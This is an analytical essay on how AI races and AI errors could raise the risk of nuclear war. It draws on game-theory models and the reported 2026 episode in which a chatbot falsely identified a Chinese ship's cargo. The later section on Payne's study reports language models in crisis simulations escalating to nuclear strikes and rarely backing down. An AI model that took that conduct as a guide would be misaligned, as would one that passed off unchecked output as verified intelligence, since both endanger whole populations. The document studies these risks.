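The left side is what the declining state would lose later through the shift in power. The right side is what it would give up by fighting today, namely the chance p of losing something its rival would have conceded, plus the damage it would suffer in the war.

Suppose that p is 0.3, q is 0.95 and w is 2, which makes the left side 1.3. The declining state attacks if c is 0.5, because the right side is then 0.8, but holds back if c is 2, because the right side is then 2.3. The two sides are equal when c is 1, a loss as large as everything at stake today.

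The result depends on several simplifications. The model assumes that the war settles matters for good, because a state that would have to fight again later has less reason to fight now. It also assumes that the war does damage only once. If the war did the same damage of 0.5 in the later period too, the total weighted damage would be 1.5 and the declining state would not attack. Finally, the model does not let the rising state give away some of its future power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have a reason to do so, and that European powers used to grant one another territory as "compensation" for this purpose.

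Fearon's own model has infinitely many periods. If each period counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ less than 1, the declining state attacks when δq − p is greater than c(1 − δ)². The rising state in his model also demands more than q, because it knows that its rival wants to avoid the cost of a later war. In the example above, this would raise the dividing line only from 1 to 1.1, even if the declining state expected to keep nothing later.

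In this theory, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans without attacking anyone. However, Fearon doubts that such worries alone caused the First World War. They made Germany more willing to risk war, and misjudgements also contributed much to its outbreak.

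For states with nuclear weapons, c is normally enormous. The destruction of a country's main cities would be far worse than almost anything it could lose in negotiations, so the model predicts peace as long as retaliation is certain. A race to AGI could change this in three ways.

The stakes could become so large that leaders would accept terrible losses. With the same p and q, a state would accept a loss of 10 only if w were above about 16, but leaders who expected permanent subjugation might well give the future that much weight. They might also expect to avoid such losses because AI had given them a way to disarm their rival. Or they might start with something they expected to lose little from, such as sabotage or a strike on data centres, and lose control of what followed.

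### No peace to be had, or a peace that leaders miss

In the example with a cost of 0.5, nothing the rising state could offer would prevent the attack. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt calls this "fundamental instability", a situation in which there is no peaceful arrangement that everyone has an interest in maintaining. It could arise if one state were about to outmatch the rest of the world and had no credible way to promise restraint, or if new technology made retaliation impossible. If the new weapons favoured the attacker, the leading state could also have reason to attack, destroying its rivals' laboratories before they caught up.

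He contrasts this with "failure to navigate", in which a workable peace exists but leaders do not reach it. They may misjudge their own strength and hold out for terms their rivals will never accept. The only workable arrangement may be so complicated or unfamiliar that nobody trusts it in time. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without human supporters might also choose a war that was bad for his country. National pride might stop leaders from accepting a deal that gave up some sovereignty.

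The difference matters to a funder because the two problems call for different work. Analysts can explain the situation to officials and prepare terms for sharing the power that comes from AI, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is the simpler way to reduce the risk. This would help most with failure to navigate. Better information does little against fundamental instability unless someone changes the payoffs, for example by giving the weaker state a secure share of what the stronger one gains or by protecting its ability to retaliate. AI tools for monitoring and enforcing treaties might eventually help too.

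The line between the two is not always sharp, because a failure to negotiate early can produce an instability that nobody can negotiate away.

### What the loser of the race would keep

The case for preventive war is strongest if the loser of the race would be left with nothing. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, for example, considers it possible that superintelligence would be a "wonder weapon" able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. In the two-period model, this corresponds to q near 1.

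Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses the same assumption to explain why rivals might deploy AGI too early. The model is about deployment, not war, but it shows what a winner-takes-all race can do to rational states. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned, and the two sides share its value V. The second mover gets a share S, and Tan sets S at about zero. With probability 1 − π the system is misaligned, and both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

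- for the first mover, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the second mover, SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state deciding whether to go first compares these two amounts. The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both, so it cancels out. The state therefore prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the first mover only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), a threshold that rises with D.

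Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose even more if its rival goes first. For example, if I is 1, D is 100, π is 0.8 and S is zero, states race to deploy once V passes 1.25, but deployment is not worthwhile for the first mover until V passes 26.25. The region widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

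Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's comparison. A state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive if its rival is also deterred. Because restraint then avoids nuclear war, the scale of the destruction such a war would cause is still a reason for restraint.

Tan's result does not depend on the second mover getting nothing. If the second mover's share, S, is 0.3 in the same example, the thresholds become about 3.1 and 37.5, with a wide region still between them. Tan's formula for the share at which this region disappears is (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D). That share is 0.49 here and approaches one half as D grows, so only a nearly equal division would eliminate the region.

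A more doubtful assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If both sides could wait while researchers made the system safer, neither would have to choose between going first and going second. Tan models a race that is already under way, but also discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the stage before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

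The risk of war depends heavily on how much power the loser of the race keeps. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world. If the United States lost, it could still credibly threaten a nuclear response to an invasion of its own territory, but not to Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, so it would lose much of its influence abroad. The winner would also win proxy wars more easily, and such wars might become more common.

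This makes a large difference in the two-period model if q is the share that the rising state can obtain later. If the weaker state's nuclear weapons limit that share to 40 percent, the benefit of attacking, w(q − p), falls from 1.3 to 0.2, which is less than p alone. Preventive war is then a mistake even if it does no damage. A secure nuclear arsenal both makes war more destructive and gives the weaker state less reason to attack.

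There are also reasons to doubt that any state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that this may require being many steps ahead in capability, not just one. A state would also need to turn better AI into large numbers of weapons, which slow progress in robotics could delay. Meanwhile, its rivals could copy or steal its models, since AI companies cannot currently keep out the best-resourced state hackers.

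Their last reason for expecting the race to stay close is that a state about to fall hopelessly behind could sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. This would keep the race close, but it would start the kind of conflict that a close race was supposed to prevent. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent, an approach they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

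Much of this depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which AI might threaten in several ways. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI-based intelligence gathering could make it much easier to find nuclear warheads, land-based missiles and submarines. Fast autonomous weapons could then attack them, along with the command systems a country needs to order a launch. Rendall, writing with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that missile defences might become good enough to stop whatever survived, but the shared authorship means this paper is not independent support. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that superintelligence could use sensors to locate an enemy's weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

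According to the editors' summary of his chapter in the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared opponent nor a perfect defence. Such a strike would be extremely complex, and no one could test it under real conditions. The defender could also respond with decoys, random movements, computers kept off all networks and new ways of delivering warheads.

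Goldstein and Salib are less certain but give physical reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons and their delivery systems rely on fairly simple technology, much of which engineers already understood in the 1950s. The United States spreads its weapons among missiles, bombers and submarines and does not connect them to a network that an attacker could hack. Better sensors would help find submarines, but seawater limits how far useful signals such as engine noise can travel. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

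An attacker that destroyed most of an arsenal could still face retaliation. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads and each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. On average, two would survive, and the chance that none survived would be only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per warhead, the attacker would face an 18 percent chance of retaliation. A cyberattack that blocked every launch order would disable all the warheads at once, so it may be a greater threat to deterrence than better submarine tracking.

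Fear of a strike can cause a war even if the strike is not feasible. According to the RAND volume's editors, Karl Mueller makes the point that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technical facts. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

Fearon's 1995 paper makes this more precise for what he calls preemptive war, in which each side wants to strike first. Let p_f be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if it strikes second. If p_f − p_s exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful settlement can hold, because at least one side will gain by attacking. Fearon thought this extreme case was rare. Even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the advantage of attacking did not conclude that war was inevitable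 whatever the diplomats agreed. More often, he suggested, the advantage of striking first leaves fewer settlements that both sides will keep, which makes other disputes more likely to end in war.

Governments would probably respond to a threat to their arsenals well before it was real. According to Goldstein and Salib, the United States might allow more people to order a launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president. More countries might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weaker state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Each of these measures would help preserve deterrence but also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. The arguments that arsenals are hard to disable are therefore good evidence that a disarming strike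 would fail, but much weaker evidence that the risk of nuclear war would not rise.

### Whether leaders would really attack

Deliberate war also requires leaders to believe that losing the race would be disastrous. Rendall and colleagues doubt they will. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. Even if they take it seriously, an attack might not destroy their rival's AI programme. China and the United States lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other to stop an activity that looks harmless.

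They allow for exceptions. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a strategic loss, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan, with its chip factories, is another danger because its status is already in dispute. Chips are also a source of future power, which makes compromise over them harder. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

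In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements show that American leaders are familiar with the idea of a decisive race, but political slogans are poor evidence of what a president would risk nuclear war to prevent. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If its leaders don't believe that winning the race would be decisive, they have little reason to fight over it.

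However, leaders' disbelief gives only temporary protection, because it would fade as AI improved and gave them more reason to worry. If they changed their minds late, they would have little time to negotiate and might face a rival that was already far ahead.

### The case that AGI would steady deterrence

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals can do or what they intend. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position between 1945 and 1962, when they went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. Kreps therefore thinks that developing AGI quickly and fairly openly might be safer than developing it slowly and secretively.

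She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions, or whether a small clash would spread. Each could run its own simulations, with shared testing methods and a common format for the results, so they would not need a single system under United Nations control. If rivals received roughly similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues mention other possible benefits, including better monitoring of arms control agreements and nuclear forces that are harder to destroy.

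Kreps acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not, and that leaders may trust forecasts that turn out to be wrong. In the same volume, Brundage objects to speed itself, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security.

Kreps's proposal deals with private information, but Fearon's theory also suggests that preventive war can happen between states that agree completely about their relative strength. A declining state might learn from an accurate forecast that it had six months left to act. Tan finds a related problem with monitoring. Reliable inspections calm a race when they show both sides that AGI is far away, but can push one side into a reckless deployment when they show that the other is close to success. Better knowledge would reduce the risk from misjudgement but might increase the risk from a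 foreseeable shift in power.

### How far to raise the estimate

None of these works measures how much a race to AGI would add to the yearly risk of nuclear war, and the only figure among them is Cotton-Barratt's rough factor of ten in either direction. A planner has to estimate the multiplier on that risk from the conditions that deliberate war requires. The leaders of a nuclear-armed state must believe that a rival is about to gain a large and lasting advantage, that no available promise would protect them, and that some form of attack would be better than waiting.

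The table starts from the median forecast of the nuclear experts Williams and colleagues surveyed, which was 0.24 percent a year, or 1.2 percent over five years. It then adds the chance of a confrontation over AGI that meets these conditions, multiplied by the chance that the confrontation ends in nuclear war. All the figures in the first two columns are illustrative.

| Chance of such a confrontation in five years | Chance that it becomes nuclear war | Total five-year risk | Multiple of the original risk |
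|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| 35% | 10% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 20% | 11.1% | 9.3 |

The first row roughly represents the view of someone who shares all of Rendall and colleagues' doubts. The last row would require a 50% chance of an extreme crisis within five years, which is difficult to defend while leaders seem unsure about superintelligence and arsenals remain hard to disable. According to the same survey, even an invasion of Taiwan or a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would only double or triple the risk, so a tenfold increase for the whole transition would have to come from something much worse.

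A multiplier of two to four seems reasonable for the transition as a whole, though this is a judgement and some of the experts may already have allowed for AI in their answers. It would raise the annual risk from 0.24 percent to between about 0.5 and 1 percent. A factor of ten would be easier to justify for a particular year in which one state's AI was visibly moving ahead of the rest, a test had shown that submarines were no longer safe, or governments had begun to automate their launch decisions. If the leading states stayed close in AI capability and their arsenals remained secure, the multiplier should be near one. It could fall below one if AI also gave them better warning of each other's intentions.

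## How errors by present AI systems could lead to nuclear war

Nuclear war could also begin by mistake, without AGI or anyone's beliefs about AGI playing a part. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, choose targets and write reports. If people act on a wrong answer from one of these systems, two nuclear powers could end up in a fight that neither planned.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a report circulated within the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and AI had helped to produce it. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, and the Israeli news site Ynetnews gives a full account.

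1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapon components.
3. The analyst used AI again to put this finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, then sent it out.
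4. Officers took it for ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

The third step may have mattered as much as the second. The second use of AI made an unchecked answer look like the work of people who had checked it. Most people know that a chatbot can be wrong, but officers are used to relying on reports in the standard format.

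The story comes entirely from unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of them told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two described the boarding party and the aircraft. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A Pentagon official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations.

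Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate alleged failures of US military AI, including reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The material the senators released does not independently establish that the failures happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

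It is also unclear how much AI is to blame. In 1993, before analysts had chatbots, the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. AI probably makes such errors more frequent because it lets one person finish a report much faster. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI also increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

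### From a boarding to a nuclear war

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war." The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed this to "almost started World War III." Neither phrase shows how far the incident was from nuclear war.

If the boarding had gone ahead, nuclear war would still have required at least three more steps: China responding with force, the two governments letting a clash over one ship grow into sustained fighting, and one of them deciding that using nuclear weapons was better than losing or settling. Leaders could have stopped at any of these points, and the Americans would have had an unusually good reason to, since a search of the hold would have shown them their mistake.

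If each of the three steps has a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, a mistaken boarding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war. These numbers are illustrative, but 1 in 10 for the last step roughly matches Williams and colleagues' survey of nuclear experts, which implies that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would add about ten percentage points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe.

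The added yearly risk is the number of mistaken operations in a year multiplied by the chance that each leads to nuclear war. One such boarding every two years, at 1 in 1,000 each, would add 0.05 percentage points to the 0.24 percent a year implied by the same experts' forecast, an increase of about a fifth. The result depends heavily on the chances of escalation. If each step had a one-in-five chance, the chance that a boarding leads to nuclear war would be eight times as large, or 1 in 125, and the total yearly risk would rise to 0.64 percent.

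Nobody outside the military knows how often such mistakes come close to the use of force. One source told CNN that the chatbot's error was not an isolated case, but the other errors may not have sent armed personnel towards a foreign ship. Escalation would be more likely if a government was already preparing to fight over Taiwan, or feared that its rival was about to win a race to AGI, because it would be more likely to see a boarding as the start of an attack. Errors would then increase the risk from rivalry as well as adding a risk of their own.

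### What pledges of human control cover

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A senior Trump administration official has since said that the administration also supports human control, according to Futurism. But the Biden-Xi statement is not binding, and it covers only part of what could go wrong.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article by a retired American general for the Arms Control Association, explains why AI errors could lead to nuclear war even if people control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. A promise that people will control the decision covers deciding, and perhaps directing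 the forces, but not monitoring. A false picture of the situation could lead a president to make a disastrous decision even if no AI took part in deciding.

Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its launch procedures or the communications that support them. But he thought states would almost certainly use AI in neighbouring systems, such as intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning software. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many others feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

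Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in a 2022 United Nations working paper, saying they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover intelligence and early warning, though the paper does not mention AI. The US State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version does not refer to nuclear weapons.

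None of these promises would have prevented the ship incident. Boarding a ship is not a nuclear launch, and people were in charge throughout. An analyst chose to ask the chatbot and send out the report, officers decided to act on it, and officials called the operation off. The incident would not have broken even a promise to keep people in control of every use of force.

Human approval is a useful check only if the approver has an independent way to find errors. Suppose a chatbot misreads one manifest in fifty, and an officer who examines the manifest catches nine in ten of those mistakes. Only one approved report in 500 would then be wrong. An officer who saw only the finished report would catch hardly any mistakes, so almost one approved report in fifty would be wrong. Shanahan also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, which he expects to be worse under stress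 and time pressure.

He recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This rule would address the right problem, but it would not have covered the ship report, which had nothing to do with nuclear planning. To cover such errors, it would have to apply to any intelligence that could lead to the use of force against a nuclear power.

#### Accurate information is not enough

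Leaders can also make terrible decisions with accurate information. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, emphasises "psychic numbing," in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American military deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent supported it, and in a separate group, 27.6 percent supported a strike that would kill 2 million. When participants then saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, apparently because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

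The experiment suggests that the list of options can affect the choice, even when every casualty estimate is correct. Software that helped planners produce a longer list of nuclear options could therefore make nuclear use more likely, even if it made no factual errors. But the experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, who may decide differently from a president with advisers.

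#### Early warning

Leaders have the least time to check for errors when a warning system reports incoming missiles, because they may have only minutes if they want to launch before the missiles land. In 1983 a Soviet system wrongly reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm.

AI could help such systems detect and track missiles better, as Shanahan acknowledges. But real attacks are so rare that even an excellent system would produce mostly false alarms. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and the system raises a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, an alarm has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, even if the system never misses an attack. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Yet an officer who had never seen a false alarm in their career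 might be less inclined than Petrov to doubt an alarm.

Erin Dumbacher argued in *Foreign Affairs* that people should stay in control of early warning at least until engineers can stop AI systems from making things up. Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of her essay, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, also describes her concern that a deepfake, a convincing fake video or recording, might persuade a leader that a rival was about to attack.

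#### Reasons to abandon the pledge

A government might also find it useful to give up human control, or to pretend to. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could get his own country destroyed. If he hands the decision to a machine in advance, he can no longer back down. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way.

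Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises an experiment on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. For some participants, people controlled the strike, and for others an automated system did. With the automated system, the public was over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence.

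Most participants did not change their position, so the advantage was modest. But even a modest advantage gives an aggressive government some reason to automate its threats, and its rivals could not easily tell a real system from a bluff.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

AI could also influence a crisis through the advice it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers to see how language models reason about nuclear weapons. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

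On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender to thermonuclear launch. They were described to the models in words, without numbers showing which were more extreme.

Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did nothing to stop the models from escalating to the nuclear level. Strategic nuclear attacks, the most destructive kind, were rare but occurred. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

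Part of the escalation came from a rule that imitated technical failures and unauthorised actions by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the affected side knew that this was an accident. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that they happened only after a game had reached the nuclear threshold. Two-thirds of the strategic nuclear wars resulted from this rule rather than from a model's decision, but there were so few of these wars that one or two games could have changed the proportion.

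The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33 percent of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 percent. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline.

These games cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. The models had no population to protect, and every game ended with a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. The instructions described the leader of one of the two states as tolerant of risk. Only models played, so the study does not show whether people would have been more cautious in the same positions.

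Some evidence suggests that language models would act aggressively in a crisis. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis, in which the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports on another set of games that year, in which Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University gave five commercially available models the role of strategic decision-makers and was disturbed by the pattern she saw. But a model used as an adviser does not give orders, and companies have replaced many of the tested models with newer ones that may behave differently.

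The games are more useful as a warning about taking advice from models. If a model's willingness to escalate depends on whether the question mentions a deadline, a general and a diplomat could get opposite recommendations about the same crisis if only one of them mentions one. If models seldom propose backing down, staff who use them to draw up options might give their leader too few ways to de-escalate.

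### Neglect and priority

Biddle, Slovic and Lin think the public debate has concentrated on the wrong kind of AI. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, Sam Biddle (2026) complains that politicians and journalists are preoccupied with rogue AI while few ask whether the Department of Defense could end humanity. He writes that the ship incident could have led to human extinction, and that it happened under direct human supervision. Slovic and Lin argue more narrowly in their *Bulletin* essay that present systems could contribute to a nuclear war by misleading or overwhelming fallible leaders, so institutions need safeguards now, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

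The more limited argument is well supported, and it strengthens the case for putting nuclear war first, since armed forces already use these systems. But Biddle's contrast between a real danger and imaginary ones does not establish which is larger. An incident that ended harmlessly shows that a certain kind of mistake can happen, but it provides little evidence about how often such a mistake would lead to nuclear war, and none about whether humanity would recover from such a war.

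The earlier figures allow a rough comparison with the risk from superintelligence. If mistaken operations add 0.05 percentage points a year to the risk of nuclear war, and humanity would never recover from 2 percent of such wars, these mistakes add 0.001 percentage points a year to existential risk. Ord's one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.1 percent a year, a hundred times as much. With the higher chances of escalation, and if humanity would never recover from 10 percent of such wars, the risk from mistakes would be 0.04 percent a year, more than a third of Ord's figure. Someone would therefore need quite pessimistic assumptions about both escalation and recovery to rank these errors alongside superintelligence on the size of the risk alone.

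This work could still be a good use of money if it were neglected, but the general subject of AI and nuclear weapons is not. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that it has been discussed at the United Nations, at several US-China summits and in Congress. Researchers have studied it too. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* covers the degraded information that worries Slovic and Lin, but lists questions that would need answers before anyone could judge how large the danger is.

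Everyday checks on military AI seem to get much less attention. American officials told CNN that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before an operation. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh in 2025 that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to a government audit described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

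This is good evidence of neglect, but a private funder may be able to do little about it directly. The Pentagon had already authorised the seven empty posts, and only the military can require its analysts to check a manifest. Outsiders could study how such errors spread or press for better rules. An official with authority over intelligence standards could do more at little cost, and might well be right to prioritise this work even if superintelligence is the greater danger.

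## Which work can be left to later, cheaper AI

A rule about checking intelligence reports reduces risk as soon as officers follow it, but research often takes years to have an effect. If AI will soon do the same research for a small fraction of the cost, a funder may do better to wait. People who would put nuclear war first and people who would put superintelligence safety first both use this argument to justify leaving work on the other problem until later.

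### The argument for deferral, and a test

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse state the argument for leaving work to later AI as an objection to their own view. Many of the problems they expect from rapid AI progress would arise only after someone had built superintelligence. By then, the superintelligence would either have taken over or be able to solve those problems. On this argument, alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

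They think some problems can be left to later AI. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until that happens, because the AI's output will then far exceed the chemist's. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

But superintelligence may arrive too late to solve a problem, or people may be unable or unwilling to use it. The replies that MacAskill and Moorhouse give amount to four questions about any piece of work:

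1. Could the danger strike before the help arrives?
2. Will a chance to act close before then?
3. Does the work involve delays that more intelligence cannot shorten?
4. Are decision-makers likely to lack the help, or to distrust it?

A yes to any of them is a reason to start now.

A group might seize power in a country early, using AI that was powerful but well short of superintelligence. Nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the old government, because the new rulers would control it. Sometimes it is easier to delay a danger than to get AI's help sooner. For example, governments could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems yet, so that people could consult superintelligence before deciding how to govern space.

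Chances to act can disappear because early decisions tend to last. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many military drones they build years later. The last major agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence.

Institutions, people and the physical world all cause delays. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn a subject well enough to make good decisions about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

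In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best public AI models. Leaders might also ignore good advice, since they already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train staff now, and developers can start building a record of accurate forecasts that would give officials a reason to trust their systems. That trust has to match how reliable the systems are, whereas the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship trusted a report too much.

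### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, and four reasons to start early.

Nearsightedness means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that another risk was more urgent, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools would have made it easier later. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

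Course setting means checking whether a field is going in the right direction and correcting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several. The movement wastes less work if it notices this early.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do that take little effort to maintain. Students usually get a degree at the start of a career so that they have more years to use it. Similarly, the earlier an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

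Growth means using labour now to get more of it later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Growth would slow once most of the people likely to join had joined, and growing too fast could change the movement's values or cause it to collapse.

Serial depth is the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is built, no matter how many builders there are. A long chain of discoveries may need an early start for the same reason. Ord was least sure about this consideration because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of at most a couple of years.

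He concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the research on specific risks later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was credible or attract other academics to the subject. At the time, the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, about 25 years away.

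That decade is now over. Forecasts of AGI range from about 2030 to 2050, and researchers can now experiment on systems much more like the ones they worry about. By Ord's reasoning, research on specific risks should take a larger share of effort than it did in 2014. If AGI arrives in 2030, recruits will also have little time to find and train others.

### An example with fifty times the output

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and that in three years AI multiplies their output by fifty at no extra cost. The field will then do as much in a year as 5,000 of today's researchers would. If one of the 100 spends this year on work that AI could have done later, that work saves the future field 1/5,000 of a year, or a little under two hours.

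The same work is worth more if people need the results soon after the jump. The table counts output in researcher-years and assumes the whole increase comes at the end of the third year.

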